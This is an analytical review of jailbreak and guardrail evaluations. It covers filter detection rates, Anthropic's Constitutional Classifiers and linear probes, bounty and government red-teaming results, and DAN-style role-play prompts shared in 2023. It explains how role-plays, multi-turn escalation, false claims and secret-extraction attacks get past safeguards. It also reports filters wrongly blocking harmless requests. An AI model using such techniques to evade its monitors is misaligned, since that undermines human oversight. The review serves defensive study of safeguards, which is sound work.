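Llama Guard flagged only 4% of GPT-4o's answers to the nested-fiction attack. GPT-4o gave a harmful answer in only 5% of the attempts, so the low flag rate does not indicate that the filter was failing.

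The pass rate was 13% for GPT-4o and 9% for Vicuna-7B, even though GPT-4o resisted the attack far better. The rate also counts failed attacks, and at least 8 of the 13 attempts that passed on GPT-4o had failed to get a harmful answer.

### Conversations that turn harmful

The low output detection for the multi-turn attack is a clearer failure. GPT-4o gave harmful answers in 43% of attempts, but Llama Guard flagged only 11% of its answers. Even if every flagged answer was harmful, the filter missed 32 of every 43 harmful answers, or about three quarters. On GPT-4 Turbo, it missed at least 18 of every 32. o3 did better as a filter, flagging 39% of GPT-4o's answers.

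Xin and colleagues nevertheless conclude that filters can detect this attack effectively, since Llama Guard flagged 95% of the inputs and only 4% of attempts passed both checks. The first table gives a reason to doubt the input figure. Each of the six filters flagged conversations that begin harmlessly and escalate slowly at a rate within one percentage point of its rate for blunt requests, although the slow escalation should be harder to detect.

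The most likely explanation is that the input filters received text about as explicit as the original request, or possibly the request itself. If so, the 95% figure is weak evidence of how an input filter would handle a real conversation of this kind, and the output figures are the better guide.

Another 2025 evaluation, *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Wang, Ji and colleagues), also reports weaker results against multi-turn attacks. It tested 13 versions of published filters and similar defences. In the hardest attack, several language models plan a conversation together and revise it as they go. This attack got harmful answers from an undefended Llama 3 8B for 91 of 100 requests. For 11 of the 13 defences, the rate was still above 90% with the defence in place.

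### Reading the prompt or the whole exchange

Wang and colleagues also tested three filters in two positions. In one, the filter classified only the user's prompt. In the other, it acted as an exchange classifier, classifying the prompt and answer together. The table gives the attack success rate on Llama 3 8B, averaged over nine attacks. Without any filter, the rate was 23.7%.

| Filter | Prompt only | Prompt and answer |
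|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 22.7% | 22.5% |
| WildGuard | 14.3% | 15.8% |
| GuardReasoner | 13.5% | 14.1% |

Having the filter read the answer as well as the prompt barely changed the number of successful attacks. The choice of filter mattered much more. GuardReasoner, which reasons step by step before giving a verdict, stopped over 40% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, while Llama Guard stopped about 5%.

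The attack success rate is a fairer way to compare the two checks than another measure in the same paper, the share of attacks that got past Llama Guard. That share was 70.4% when Llama Guard read only the prompt and 22.5% when it read the exchange, but only the first figure includes prompts that the model went on to refuse.

The main benefit of reading the answer was fewer false positives. On a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, WildGuard wrongly flagged more than 10% when it read only the prompt and less than 5% when it also read the answer. A question that uses an alarming word may be ambiguous, but an ordinary answer usually resolves the ambiguity. Reading the answer also adds delay, because these filters have to wait until the model has finished. Anthropic's exchange classifier reduces this delay by judging the answer while the model writes it.

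Filters help more when the model itself refuses less, as results for older models show. Wang and colleagues also tested 1,000 jailbreak prompts that people had shared online, the category in their study closest to the role-plays of 2023. Without a filter, Vicuna-13B gave harmful answers to 47.4% of them. The figure fell to 25.0% when Llama Guard checked the exchange and to 19.4% when it checked only the prompt.

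### Harmless requests that filters block

In Xin and colleagues' test, Llama Guard flagged about 25 of the 417 harmless requests (a false positive rate of 6%), and o3 flagged about 58 (14%). PromptGuard flagged all of them, even though the researchers had set its threshold at 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The filters wrongly flagged requests such as one for a tutorial on how bomb technology has evolved over recent decades and one for a poem about the Holocaust and the Nazi party. Xin and colleagues blame words such as "bomb", which appear in both harmless and harmful requests. Most mistakes concerned physical harm, followed by privacy and sexual content.

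Some of the labels are debatable. The "harmless" set also contains a request for instructions on accessing a cash machine remotely and another for a social media thread on the most common methods of suicide. A provider could reasonably want to block the first and handle the second with care. The benchmark counts flagging either one as a false positive, so the reported false positive rates may be somewhat too high.

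Of the useful filters, o3 caught the most attacks but also made the most mistakes on harmless requests. It took 7.2 seconds and cost just under one cent per exchange, while Llama Guard took 0.03 seconds. Checking a million daily exchanges with o3 would cost about $9,600 a day. This is one reason for two-stage designs like that of Cunningham and colleagues.

### Three commercial platforms

Companies that build on a cloud platform can usually switch on its filters along with the model. Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* compared three unnamed cloud platforms in tests that ended before 10 March 2025. Unit 42 belongs to Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor that sells protection for AI systems and so has a commercial interest in finding gaps.

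The team ran the same model on all three platforms and set every filter to its strictest level. It tested them with 123 attacks from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, using only attacks that human reviewers had confirmed as successful in earlier tests. It also sent 1,000 harmless prompts, most of them everyday questions and tasks.

| | Platform 1 | Platform 2 | Platform 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks the input filter blocked, of 123 | 65 | 112 | 114 |
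| Harmful answers the output filter blocked, of 14 | 9 | 13 | 8 |
| Harmless prompts the input filter blocked, of 1,000 | 1 | 6 | 131 |

Role-plays made up most of the attacks that the input filters missed: 42 of 51 on Platform 1, 10 of 11 on Platform 2 and 7 of 9 on Platform 3. (If Platform 1 blocked 65 of the 123 attacks, it should have missed 58, not 51, and the article doesn't explain the difference.) These counts alone don't show that role-plays get through more easily than other attacks. If about four fifths of the 123 attacks were role-plays, a filter that missed attacks at random would produce much the same pattern. Unit 42 would need to compare the miss rate for role-plays with the rate for all other attacks.

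For the output test, the team turned off the input filters. The model refused 109 of the 123 attacks by itself and gave harmful answers to the other 14. The output filters blocked between 8 and 13 of these. Most of the harmful answers that got through came from role-plays, some of which also gave an innocent-sounding reason for the request.

Fourteen harmful answers are too few to rank the platforms, because changing one verdict shifts a filter's catch rate by 7 percentage points. The test still shows that commercial output filters could miss harmful answers even at their strictest settings.

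Platform 3's input filter stopped two more attacks than Platform 2's but blocked 125 more harmless prompts. Of the 131 harmless prompts that Platform 3's filter blocked, 95 were maths questions. The output filters almost never blocked an answer to a harmless prompt. Unit 42 attributes this largely to the model, which gave safe answers to harmless questions and so left little for the filters to block by mistake.

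### Defences that work only on the input

*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) uses mostly newer open models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. The August 2026 audit covered six defences that act on the user's prompt or on the conversation. It tested five of them against 100 single-message attacks, including role-plays and hypothetical scenarios, on each of six models.

The average attack success rate was 13.3% without a defence and between 10.7% and 16.0% with one. No defence lowered the average much, and two raised it slightly. One defence raised the success rate on Microsoft's Phi-4 from 24% to 38%. The choice of model mattered far more than the defence. Without a defence, four of the six models refused all 100 attacks, while IBM's Granite 4.1 gave harmful answers to 56.

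Most of these defences target machine-optimised strings, which look unusual or stop working when someone changes a few characters. A fluent story has neither weakness, so the audit is good evidence that such defences don't suit role-based attacks. It provides little evidence about classifiers that judge meaning.

Pratap and colleagues tested the sixth defence, a monitor that follows the whole conversation, on multi-turn attacks instead. It flagged 306 of the 2,526 conversations in which the attack succeeded (12.1%) and 523 of the 3,474 others (15.1%). They count those 523 flags as false alarms, but the conversations appear to have been failed attacks, not ordinary chats, so the flags weren't necessarily mistakes. Even so, a monitor that flags failed attacks more often than successful ones isn't much use for stopping harm. The researchers chose the monitor's stopping rule themselves, and the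 monitor's developers had reported a 93% success rate on a different benchmark.

The audit used Llama Guard 3 8B to judge which answers were harmful, with human checks on a sample, but it didn't test output filters. If that classifier misses harmful answers as often as some of the other studies suggest, the real attack success rates were higher than reported.

### A filter that looks for a known secret

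An output filter can do much better when it looks for something exact. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) hid three secrets, including a login token, in the instructions of a Gemini 2.5 Pro chatbot. Most of the team work for Swept AI, which sells security testing for AI systems.

The attacker was another system built on the same model. It made ten attempts per round for up to 500 rounds and developed the ones that revealed the most. Its strategies included role-plays and false claims of authority. Four defences that relied on the chatbot to follow security instructions all failed within 277 rounds. A filter on the attacker's messages failed in round 39.

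The output filter simply blocked any answer that contained text from the hidden instructions. It leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks, which covered runs with this filter alone and runs that combined it with the other defences. (The paper describes six runs of 5,000 attacks each, which would make 30,000.)

The result was close to guaranteed, however, because Deep and colleagues counted a leak only when an answer contained a secret or a stretch of the instructions word for word, and the filter blocks much the same text. They acknowledge that both the filter and the count could miss a reworded or encoded leak.

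The output filter may also have been less essential than the headline result suggests. When the team removed it but kept all the other defences, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something. The worst leak scored 0.10 on a scale where one complete secret scores 0.30, so no attack in that run extracted a whole secret in its original form.

A filter can check for a known secret much more easily than for harm. Suppose a shop's chatbot can access a staff discount code of twelve random letters and digits. A filter can compare every answer with the code, and no story about why a customer needs it will change the result. There are nearly five billion billion possible codes, so a harmless answer will practically never contain the real one by chance.

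Nobody can write such a list for harm, because people can describe the same dangerous procedure in countless ways, and a general summary may be harmless when a detailed version isn't. A filter for harm has to judge text that its developers have never seen, so it will sometimes block harmless text and sometimes let harmful text through. Exact checks are a good choice for passwords, private records and similar data, but their success is no reason to expect the same from a filter that has to recognise weapons advice. Developers can protect secrets even more simply by keeping them out of the model's instructions, as Deep and colleagues also recommend.

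### New prompts and persistent attackers

Filter developers can train on public test prompts, deliberately or by accident, and a filter may then do well on a benchmark without being good at recognising harm. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, looked for this problem by testing ten open filter models on prompts without answers. The filter with the best overall score, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of 145 new ones. Leaving out the roughly 500 harmless prompts in the public set hardly changes the 91.0% figure.

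Training on the test prompts would explain the drop, and so would harder new prompts. Young's new prompts mostly put a request in a plausible professional or research context, and it isn't clear that a filter should block some of them. One published example is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which anyone responsible for staff training might ask. With so little context, letting it through may be correct.

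Llama Guard's results show how much detection rates depend on the test. It flagged 96% of plain harmful requests in Xin and colleagues' test, but Llama Guard 3 8B flagged only 21.8% of the harmful prompts in Young's collection. Zhao and colleagues found a similarly low rate for the same version on persuasion prompts. Most of Young's harmful prompts were jailbreaks from public collections, and some may contain only a frame with no harmful question, which leaves little harmful content for a filter to detect.

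Two of the filters in Young's test also failed by answering the prompt instead of classifying it. This happened in 13.6% of responses for one and 11.1% for the other, and some of the answers were harmful. A filter that is itself a language model can apparently stray from its task, much as a chatbot can stray from its usual character. This matters less if the surrounding software accepts only a fixed verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe" and treats any other response as "unsafe".

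New prompts solve only part of the problem, because they leave out adaptive attackers. Most of the attacks that Xin and colleagues ran were designed to defeat a model but not a filter.

The experiment by Deep and colleagues shows that a short test can mislead. Over the first 25 rounds, or 250 attacks, one defence that repeats its security rules at the start and end of the instructions leaked in 0.4% of attacks, and the worst leak was only a fragment of the instructions. By round 277, the attacker had extracted all three secrets in a single answer. The scores stayed near zero for a long time and then jumped, so no one could have predicted this from the early results.

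The pass rate on a fixed set of prompts is therefore closer to a minimum than an estimate of what a persistent attacker could achieve. Such an attacker can start with the same public prompts, keep the ones that work and improve the rest.

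## Human red-teaming of systems guarded by classifiers

Paying people to attack a system is the most direct way to learn what a persistent attacker could do. Paid testers notice which messages get blocked, change their approach, and concentrate on whatever part of the product seems weakest, whereas a fixed benchmark often tests only one component. During Anthropic's first bounty programme, a software error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output filter had fired. The error made one report look as if the tester had beaten the filters on every question, and a benchmark of the filter alone would have missed it.

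The results depend on who the testers are, how much they can earn and how much feedback they get, so a count of successful attacks means little unless we know how much effort produced it. The attacks can also be reused in benchmarks. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, takes its attacks from public contests. The company relaunched its contest in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, 2026).

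### Defining and grading a universal jailbreak

Anthropic's bounties reward universal jailbreaks. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) define one as a prompting strategy that reliably gets detailed harmful information on the vast majority of questions in a domain. They are mainly worried about a beginner trying to make a weapon, who would need good answers at many steps and couldn't tell which answers were wrong.

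Suppose a project needs ten detailed answers and the attacker has an independent 60% chance of getting each one. The chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues use a similar calculation, which they call illustrative, to argue that partial success is worth much less than it seems. Real attackers can retry failed questions, and an attack that works on one question is more likely to work on the next, so the true figure would be higher.

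This target disappointed Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have shown concerning gaps. His objection is fair when the attacker is an expert who lacks only one step. The bounties did pay for partial success, in proportion to the number of questions answered, and in its later tests Anthropic counts any attack that gets answers to more than five of eight questions as a "high-risk vulnerability". In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a finer scale that grades a jailbreak by the capability it gives an attacker, its scope and how easy it is to deploy, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026).

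To grade a tester's answer, Anthropic has a version of the model without safeguards generate answers to the same question. A language model lists the key pieces of information in those answers, and a second run of the language model counts how many appear in the tester's answer. The tester's answer passes if it scores at least half the unguarded model's average.

This procedure measures how much of the unguarded model's information came through, but not whether the information is correct. Longer answers also tend to score higher because they have more chances to mention something on the list.

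### How the first Constitutional Classifiers work

The "constitution" in the name is a written list of the kinds of content the filters should allow and block. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not mustard gas. The allowed categories matter as much as the forbidden ones, because a filter trained only on examples of forbidden chemistry may block all chemistry.

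A language model without refusal training then uses the list to write example questions in every category, with both harmful and harmless answers. Anthropic also translates and paraphrases these examples or rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, and uses an automated attacker to generate more variations. It adds harmless text from contractors so that the filters also learn what ordinary use looks like. If a new danger appears, the developers can change the list and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

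Anthropic uses the examples to train two filters, both of them language models. The input classifier reads the user's message and has to catch harmful requests as well as attempts to make the answer unintelligible to the output classifier.

The output classifier reads only the answer, and after every token it estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful. Its estimate might be 0.02 after a polite opening, 0.15 after some textbook chemistry and 0.80 once the answer starts giving a dangerous procedure. With a threshold of 0.5, the system would stop the answer there. The user keeps any text already shown, so the classifier has to predict harmful content before it appears. Because stopping an answer can't be undone, part of the classifier's training uses the highest estimate so far, not the latest one.

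### Two months of paid attacks

Anthropic tested a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. It invited 405 of 800 applicants to try to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and about 183 of those invited took an active part. The top prize was $15,000, and Anthropic paid out $95,000 in all. Testers knew how the system worked, and for most of the programme they could resubmit an attack once after learning which of the attack's answers had passed.

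The red-teamers submitted 113 reports. No report answered all ten questions with half the detail of the unguarded model, though nine answered more than six at that level. When Sharma and colleagues required full detail, no report answered more than five questions, and no red-teamer answered more than six even when all of their reports were combined.

The highest-scoring reports succeeded mostly by exploiting the grading rather than by defeating the classifiers. Many of their answers were long and full of tangential detail, and Sharma and colleagues believe these were much less useful than their scores suggest. The results also depended heavily on the choice of questions. More than 30 reports answered the easiest question, and only four answered the hardest.

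The researchers estimated from usage logs that testers spent 4,720 hours red-teaming, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The often-quoted figure of over 3,000 hours comes from the low end of that interval. The estimate may be too high because the researchers calibrated it on the hours testers reported.

A more serious problem is that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which is too many refusals for a commercial chatbot. The bounty result shows that very strict classifiers can resist skilled attackers for two months, but we need other evidence to know whether a usable version can.

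Sharma and colleagues also replayed a random tenth of the testers' prompts against different combinations of safeguards:

| Safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| Refusal training | 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The rate without safeguards is low because many testers had changed the meaning of the questions. The input classifier accounted for most of the reduction in successful attacks, and the output classifier removed three quarters of the successes that remained. The table has no row for the output classifier alone, so it doesn't show how well that classifier would have worked by itself. In a separate test on kinds of attack absent from the training examples, output classifiers did better than input classifiers. This fits the argument that an answer is easier to judge than the message that produced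 it, because attackers can vary the message more freely.

### A usable version and a public challenge

To make a version that Anthropic could deploy, the team used smaller classifiers, narrowed the rules to chemical weapons and greatly expanded the list of allowed content. In an automated test with 10,000 computer-generated attacks, 86% succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its refusal training alone, and 4.4% succeeded with the classifiers added. The team had already discarded attacks that failed on a model without refusal training, so the 86% is the success rate for a selection of strong attacks, not for jailbreaks in general.

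The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. On 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points (19 conversations), which was not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week attacking a system guarded by classifiers. Participants tried to get the system to answer eight questions about chemical weapons, and 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of the four attacks to be universal and another to be borderline, and paid the four winners a total of $55,000.

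This was a fairer test than the first bounty because the filters no longer refused half of all traffic. They still failed within a week, but some conditions favoured the attackers. Attackers learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week and didn't act against people who kept triggering them.

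### Judging an answer with its conversation

Further testing showed that, by design, the output classifier could miss answers that were harmful only in context, because it checked the answer without the conversation. The input classifier checked the question, but it ran before there was an answer.

Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could use this gap, though doing so lowered the quality of the answers. One attack cut Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%, an example of the jailbreak tax. The difference between the two results worried the researchers because it suggests that other attacks could reduce the score even less.

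Constitutional Classifiers++, the team's successor to the original system, replaces its two filters with an exchange classifier. This needed no special training, because the team simply ran the existing type of input classifier on the growing answer as well as the input. To compare the old and new systems fairly, they set both to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

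Testers then attacked both systems with eight weapons questions. They found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the old system in 695,000 queries, and 2 in the new one in 226,000. The rate fell by a little over half, from 0.0187 to 0.0088 per thousand queries.

With so few findings, luck could account for much of this. If findings turn up independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. A count of 13 is then compatible, at the 95% level, with a true average of 6.9 to 22.2, or 0.010 to 0.032 per thousand queries over 695 thousand queries. A count of 2 is compatible with an average of 0.24 to 7.2, or 0.001 to 0.032 per thousand, a range that contains the whole of the first.

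Overlapping ranges don't rule out a real difference between the two systems, but the counts alone don't show which is stronger. The exchange classifier received 24.5% of all the queries, so if the two systems were equally strong, it should have had about 3.7 of the 15 findings. The chance of it having two or fewer would be about one in four.

The real uncertainty is larger, because the findings weren't fully independent. One tester may turn a single idea into several reports, or spend thousands of queries on an idea that fails. The old system also guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, while the new one guarded Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues think this difference matters little, since their earlier work suggested that the classifiers determine most of a system's resistance.

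Some other evidence supports the new design. Four of the attacks on the old system could get answers to all eight questions, and testers reported spending 27 hours on average to find them. Only one attack on the exchange classifier could do so, and it took 100 hours to find. One attack is too few for a reliable comparison, but the researchers also had a specific reason to expect an improvement, since the new classifier reads a part of the conversation that the old one did not.

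### Two stages and a probe

The exchange classifier needed 50% more computation than the pair of classifiers it replaced. The team reduced the computation with a two-stage cascade. The first filter uses little computation and can tolerate many false alarms, because a false alarm only triggers a second check that the user never notices.

In the final version, the low-compute filter is a linear probe. As the model generates text, the probe multiplies each of the model's activations by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a score for harm. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a medium-sized open model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate language model would need about 8 billion.

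It is hard to train a probe to work in the middle of an answer, because each training label covers a whole exchange. Suppose two answers begin with the same paragraph of school chemistry, and only one goes on to describe a weapon. Ordinary training would pull the score for the shared paragraph towards the middle, as if it were half harmful. The researchers gave most weight to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm, so it could score the opening as harmless in both cases. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens, so one odd word wouldn't stop an answer.

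On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe did almost as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, which requires much more computation, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions. Combining the two worked better than using either alone because they tended to make different mistakes. In the benchmark by Xin and colleagues, by contrast, Llama Guard's input and output checks tended to miss the same attempts. Reading activations seems to give a filter information that it doesn't get from the text.

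When the probe's score is high enough, the final system consults the classifier and combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

A positive score counts towards harm and a negative one against it. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −1, the combined score is 1.1 − 0.45 = 0.65, so the classifier's score lowers the total but leaves it positive. Whether the system blocks the answer depends on the threshold.

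The table compares the four systems. The intervals are Poisson intervals like those above, and computation is shown relative to the original pair of classifiers.

| System | Findings / queries | Findings per 1,000 queries (95% interval) | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 13 / 695,000 | 0.0187 (0.010–0.032) | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 / 226,000 | 0.0088 (0.001–0.032) | 150 |
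| Two-stage cascade | 5 / 569,000 | 0.0088 (0.003–0.021) | 27.8 |
| Cascade with probe | 1 / 198,000 | 0.0051 (0.0001–0.028) | 3.5 |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. They found no attack that got the system to answer all eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model. At the original system's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced between three and four findings, so a single finding is encouraging but again not conclusive.

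The evidence is stronger if we treat the three newer systems as one group. Together they had 8 findings in 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the original, the chance of so few would be slightly under 5%. This is a rough check, because the questions, payments and protected models changed between programmes.

A universal jailbreak may exist even if a bounty doesn't find one. The programme for the two-stage cascade found none either, but expert testers outside the programme broke that system with substantial effort. The final system has had less testing than the cascade.

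### Flags per million exchanges

The new system also interrupts fewer people. The original classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, while the final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes this as an 87% drop and reports that the system adds about 1% to computation, down from 23.7%.

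Most of the fall from 3,800 to 500 probably has little to do with the new design. The first figure is based on 19 conversations, while the second counts individual queries, and a conversation may contain many queries. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the original design on real traffic, it refused only 730 queries per million. The final system's 500 is about a third lower than that. The exchange classifier and the first cascade refused even fewer, 380 and 360 per million, so adding the probe saved a great deal of computation but seems to have caused a few extra refusals.

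The scope of the rules matters more than any of these differences. The 0.38% flag rate was for rules that covered only chemical weapons. With the original rules, which covered all four kinds of weapon, a classifier trained the same way flagged about 1.74% of traffic.

Blocking every exchange that the cascade's probe flags would make the system unusable, so a second stage checks each flagged exchange first. Out of a million exchanges, the probe passes about 55,000 to the second stage, which clears more than 99% of them.

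These averages also don't show which users are flagged most. Most people never ask a chatbot about toxins, so they will almost never trigger these filters, but a chemist or microbiologist may trigger them often. A rate of 500 flags per million would be much more disruptive if most of the flags fell on a few thousand laboratories.

### Tests by governments and outside groups

Anthropic designed its own questions, graded the answers with its own models and chose what to publish, so outside tests are a useful check. The two main government testers are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. NIST confirms that CAISI worked with Anthropic and OpenAI to identify security problems.

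Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the two institutes tested several versions of its classifiers and found universal jailbreaks. One of these led the company to restructure its safeguards instead of only fixing that vulnerability. The testers had resources that a criminal would lack, including internal documents, unguarded models and the classifiers' scores.

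OpenAI gave AISI similar access from May 2025 to test its safeguards against biological misuse. AISI sent more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI strengthened the safeguards in response before AISI tested them again. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. Universal attacks were still possible, but OpenAI had switched off account bans for the test, and developing an attack set off so many flags that a real attacker would probably have been banned before finishing. How much bans help in practice depends on how easily a banned user can regain access.

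In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI reported finding universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. For two leading systems released six months apart, an expert needed 10 minutes to find an attack on the biological safeguards of one and over 7 hours for the other. This is a real improvement among leading systems, but AISI doesn't name the two, so outsiders can't tell which defence made the difference. More capable models were hardly any harder to break, and AISI attributes the differences between systems mostly to how much effort companies put into their defences.

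The seven hours AISI reports is the time its own experts took to succeed. It is more fairly compared with the 27 to 100 hours that successful bounty hunters reported than with the thousands of hours in Anthropic's programmes, a total that covers everyone who tried, including the many who failed.

More recent tests give a mixed picture:

- In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.
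- In May, its red team got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours, as reported in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).
- In July, the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated cost of $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both broke cheaply.
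- In November, Gray Swan measured how often a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeded. The rate was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon.

In FAR.AI's test, jailbreaks of the two weaker models cost under $300 each to find, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with FAR.AI's Adam Gleave. Gleave says the test was deliberately not the hardest possible, because the attacks didn't adapt to refusals. The $14,000 figure therefore applies only to attacks of that kind, and an adaptive attacker might need less. The test is better evidence of the gap between companies than of the absolute cost, since all four models faced the same conditions.

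Nearly all the encouraging results concern weapons, especially biology. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), AISI's red-team lead, reports that attacks took about 5 hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. Weapons are relatively easy to defend because few people need detailed instructions for legitimate reasons, so a provider can accept blocking some harmless questions. Cybersecurity is harder because the same request may come from a defender or an attacker. A jailbreak in this area led the US government to restrict Fable 5 for most of June 2026, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. A filter for fraud or harassment would face a similar difficulty, and its error rates could be much worse than those of a filter for nerve agents.

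### Role-plays and false claims among the attacks

None of the bounty programmes reports a separate success rate for role-based or false-premise attacks, so they offer only indirect evidence about frames.

In the first programme, testers tried role-plays and old persona prompts such as DAN. Sharma and colleagues note that the successful reports did not include established universal jailbreaks that leave the harmful intent explicit, even though some of these work on models without classifiers. We would expect this if a frame works on the model but does little to hide a dangerous answer from a filter. But the prototype was so strict that it may have blocked these prompts for other reasons.

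Anthropic lists role-play among the most successful strategies in the public challenge, but this doesn't show that role-play can get past the classifiers. Anthropic doesn't say how many attacks used role-play or what else those attacks contained. An attack had to get past both the model's refusal training and the classifiers, and role-play could have overcome the refusal training while another technique evaded the classifiers.

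The government tests produced the most relevant finding on false premises. They found a weakness in Anthropic's early classifiers, which the company has since patched, that let an attack escape detection entirely by using a false claim. The claim worked on the filter as well as the model, so false claims can evidently be effective against a filter that is itself a language model. An exchange classifier is exposed to this risk because its input includes the user's words as well as the answer.

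Anthropic could measure how serious this risk is using its records of more than a million red-teaming queries. It could label a sample by technique and report how often the model refused and how often the classifier fired for each. Separate figures for role-plays and false claims would show whether a framing that persuades the model also makes the exchange classifier more lenient.

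## Case reports from deployed systems

Case reports are the best source on which false stories spies and fraudsters tell a chatbot and what they do with the answers. These attackers have their own aims, and they attack the product as the company runs it, with its filters, account bans and frequent updates. Bounty hunters, by contrast, attack a system because a company pays them to, and they work through a list of questions the company wrote.

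These reports rarely include the number of failed attempts. If a company describes three spies who got help by claiming to be students, the success rate of that claim could be three in four or three in thirty thousand. Companies also choose which cases to publish and usually withhold the transcripts, so outsiders can't check whether the model would have helped without the claim. And because companies can publish only the cases they noticed, the reports leave out attackers who escaped account monitoring, which makes the monitoring look more effective than it is.

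### Prompts that people shared in 2023

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites and in open datasets. Of these, 1,405 (9.3%) were identified as jailbreaks, mostly from users' tags. Three people relabelled a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly.

Most people who posted jailbreaks were probably amateurs, since 632 of the 803 accounts posted only one. But 28 accounts kept posting for more than 100 days, and the most active one revised and shared 36 prompts over 250 days.

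Shen and colleagues call role-play a common strategy but don't say how much of the collection uses it. They sorted the jailbreaks into 131 groups by similarity of wording, and at least three of the 11 largest groups are role-based. One consists of the original DAN prompt and its close variants, another uses a pair of opposed characters, and a third sets up an imaginary world. Another group relies on the false premise that the conversation is exempt from the usual rules. The closest figure to a percentage comes from Liu and colleagues, who found pretending, a broader category than role-play, in nearly all of their prompts.

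The jailbreaks were also close in meaning to ordinary prompts for games and stories, many of which ask ChatGPT to play a character. An input filter that flagged all role-play would therefore also flag many harmless prompts.

The researchers tested the prompts by combining five from each of the 11 largest groups with 390 questions that OpenAI's usage policy barred its models from answering. The table gives the share of questions that the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 answered. For the last column, OpenAI's moderation service also checked the answers.

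| Subject of the questions | No jailbreak | With jailbreak | With jailbreak and output filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 5.3% | 51.7% | 46.5% |
| Fraud | 0.7% | 63.2% | 58.3% |
| Physical harm | 11.3% | 60.3% | 41.1% |
| Hate speech | 13.3% | 58.7% | 43.9% |
| Political lobbying | 96.7% | 89.6% | 82.2% |
| All 13 subjects | 41.0% | 68.5% | 59.4% |

GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions without any jailbreak, so the overall figure of 68.5% overstates the prompts' effect. The prompts made a very large difference on illegal activity and fraud, but they made the model slightly less helpful on lobbying, partly because it sometimes refused work that didn't suit the character it was playing.

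The output filter had little effect on average, but it was built to detect violence, hate, sexual content and similar categories, while the questions also covered fraud, legal advice and campaign emails. It removed about a third of the answers on physical harm and less than a tenth of those on fraud. With one prompt, the same filter cut the answer rate on legal questions by 71 percentage points. Legal advice doesn't fit any of the filter's categories, so it was probably reacting to the abusive language that some of the characters use, which suggests that a frame can make an answer easier to catch for reasons unrelated to its harm.

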